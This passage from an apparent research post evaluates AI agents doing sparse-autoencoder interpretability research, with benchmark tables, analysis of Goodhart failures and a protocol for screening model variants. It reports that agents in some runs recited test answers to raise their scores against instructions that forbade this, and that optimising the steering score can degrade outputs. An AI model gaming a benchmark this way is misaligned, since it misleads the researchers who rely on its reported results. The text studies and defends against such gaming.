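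Steering measures how much adding the latent's direction moves the output towards the concept, compared with the better of no intervention and a random direction.

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert latents | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |

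Kimi K3 had the best overall score of the ten agents, and Grok 4.6 was best at steering. The agents came close to the experts at finding latents that fire on the right texts, but none came close to them at steering.

The design of the task also contributes to the steering gap, which Tan and colleagues interpret as a weakness of the agents. The search tool showed only activations and ranks, so agents could not try steering before submitting a latent. They had to choose latents by their activations, which are a weak guide to a latent's effect on the model. Some of the expert latents also came from public presets for steering, which gave the experts a further advantage in the steering comparison.

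The agents' mistakes in reading their own data are harder to excuse. In two cases, an agent designed a good control and then ignored the result. Claude Opus 5, searching for a Portuguese latent, compared one sentence in three languages and submitted a latent that fired more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, searching for a clinical symptoms latent, found that its candidate fired at 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible.

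Claude Opus 5 did better with "cat". It rejected a promising latent that fired at 32.92 on a sentence about cats but at 44.00 on "Copycat killer", because it concluded that the latent detected the letters rather than the animal.

The steering score could become a poor target if agents were allowed to optimize it, because it does not penalize damaged output, which Tan and colleagues measure separately. In a task on real estate listings, Kimi K3 chose a broader latent than some other agents. This improved steering, but the share of degenerate outputs rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

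### Adversarial Goodhart or shortcuts found by search?

Reciting test answers is a causal failure because it raises the score, at any level, without making the model easier to understand. It is arguably adversarial too, since the agents had read the questions and used them against the test's stated purpose. One objection is that the agents had no goal of their own. Their instructions asked for a higher score and forbade recitation, but in some runs they pursued only the score.

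The choice of remedy depends on whether the exploit requires knowledge of the test, not on whether the agent "wanted" something else, which is hard to establish. Hiding the questions stops an agent from copying their answers, but it would not have stopped extra iterations from raising variance explained, because gradient descent finds that shortcut without any information about the benchmark.

Chanin's experiment used two optimizers. Gradient descent improved reconstruction inside each SAE, sometimes while making the SAE recover the true features less accurately. Claude chose among the resulting SAEs by F1 and MCC, so it rejected the designs in which this happened. If Claude had selected by variance explained, it would have kept them, which would have been causal Goodhart without an adversary. SAEScientist-Bench involves neither kind of failure so far, because its agents received no benchmark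 score to optimize.

### Matching remedies to mechanisms

| Mechanism | Remedies that address it |
|---|---|
| Regressional | New seeds for the winner; test data that played no part in the selection |
| Extremal | Limits on L0; early stopping; test beds with different properties |
| Causal | Models with random weights; nonsense tasks; known features or circuits |
| Adversarial | Tests that the agent cannot read or change |

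Training with more random seeds cannot fix feature absorption, because the training loss favors absorption from every starting point. Averaging 100 runs instead of one reduces the random error in the measured L0 and reconstruction error by a factor of ten, but the SAE with absorption still scores better on both metrics. Checking latents against a known concept, such as the first letter of each word, reveals where they fail to fire, even in a single run.

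The opposite mistake is to replace the metric when a variant leads because of a lucky random seed, since a new metric only gives the agent another way to score well by chance.

Early stopping works when a score is reliable up to some point, as may be the case when the number of encoder iterations increases. It doesn't help if a shortcut is available from the start, as when an agent copies a live latent to lower the dead-latent count. Researchers then need a control in which the goal stays fixed, such as a comparison with the known features in SynthSAEBench. For pruning algorithms, known circuits and nonsense tasks serve as controls.

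A hidden test can share the flaws of the visible one. An agent that improves the automated interpretability score without improving its decoder will also do well on hidden texts, because the score does not depend on the decoder. Singh and colleagues suggest exposing tests only through an interface that conceals the questions and answers, but an agent that can query the tests repeatedly could still learn from the scores by trial and error. Researchers should therefore also limit the number of attempts.

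*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* describes trade-offs between absorption, splitting (several latents sharing one concept), dead latents and latents that fire too often. An agent rewarded for reducing only one of these problems may make another worse, and controls for the first can fail to detect this.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* combined several of these remedies. It averaged multiple seeds inside the evaluation, tracked metrics that AlphaEvolve was not optimizing, and started with small runs. When the other metrics lagged behind, it looked for the cause and fixed the test before starting a larger run.

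### Testing 200 variants

Suppose an agent proposes 200 variants of a Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the main score is probing accuracy with one latent. Chanin repeated this test on one SAE and measured a standard deviation of 0.001, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Vafaii and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.002 across five training seeds of a Matryoshka SAE, which is the more relevant figure. Their SAEs had 524,000 latents, so a researcher using another size should measure the variation across seeds again.

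If all 200 variants perform the same as the baseline, the best single run will still beat it by 2.75 standard deviations on average, or about 0.0055. The following protocol keeps such differences from counting as progress.

1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose the dictionary size, the training data and an L0 of about 200 before the search, and do not let the agent change them. Train the baseline with 20 seeds to estimate its mean and standard deviation.
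2. **Screen.** Train each variant once. Check that its outputs differ from the baseline's, so that a bug does not pass for a negative result. Keep the ten highest scorers, but accept none of them yet.
3. **Retrain.** Train each of the ten with five new seeds and ignore its screening score. The standard error of the difference from the baseline is 0.002 × √(1/5 + 1/20) = 0.001. To keep the chance of any false acceptance among ten equal variants below 5%, require a lead of 2.86 standard errors, or about 0.003.
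4. **Check the decoder.** RAVEL varied by 0.004 between training seeds in the same study, though for a BatchTopK SAE. The standard error here is then 0.002, so reject a variant if its average falls more than 0.004 below the baseline.
5. **Change the conditions.** Repeat the comparison at other L0 values and on new synthetic models with different correlations and firing rates. Reject a variant if its lead disappears under small changes, or if variance explained rises while F1 and MCC fall.
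6. **Use the hidden test once.** Evaluate the best remaining variant on classification tasks that the agent has never seen. If these are as numerous and as noisy as the visible ones, a single comparison requires a lead of 1.73 standard errors, or about 0.0017.

Retraining makes the test much more sensitive. If a researcher accepted variants from single runs, the same protection against false acceptance would require a lead of about 0.009, and a variant that is truly better by 0.005 would pass only about 4% of the time. With the two stages, the same variant has roughly an 80% chance of reaching the top ten and then almost always passes retraining.

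The threshold depends heavily on the choice of score. With TPP at N = 50, just repeating the test gives a standard deviation of 0.021, so the third step would require a lead of about 0.030, almost a third of the average score.

The first three steps require 270 training runs. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* reports that an ordinary SAE with 32,000 latents took about two hours to train, and at that rate the runs would take about 540 hours on one GPU. Screening on SynthSAEBench instead would cut the 200 screening runs from 400 hours to about 67. But this would select for variants that suit the synthetic data, so a researcher who does it should carry more than ten variants forward to the language model.
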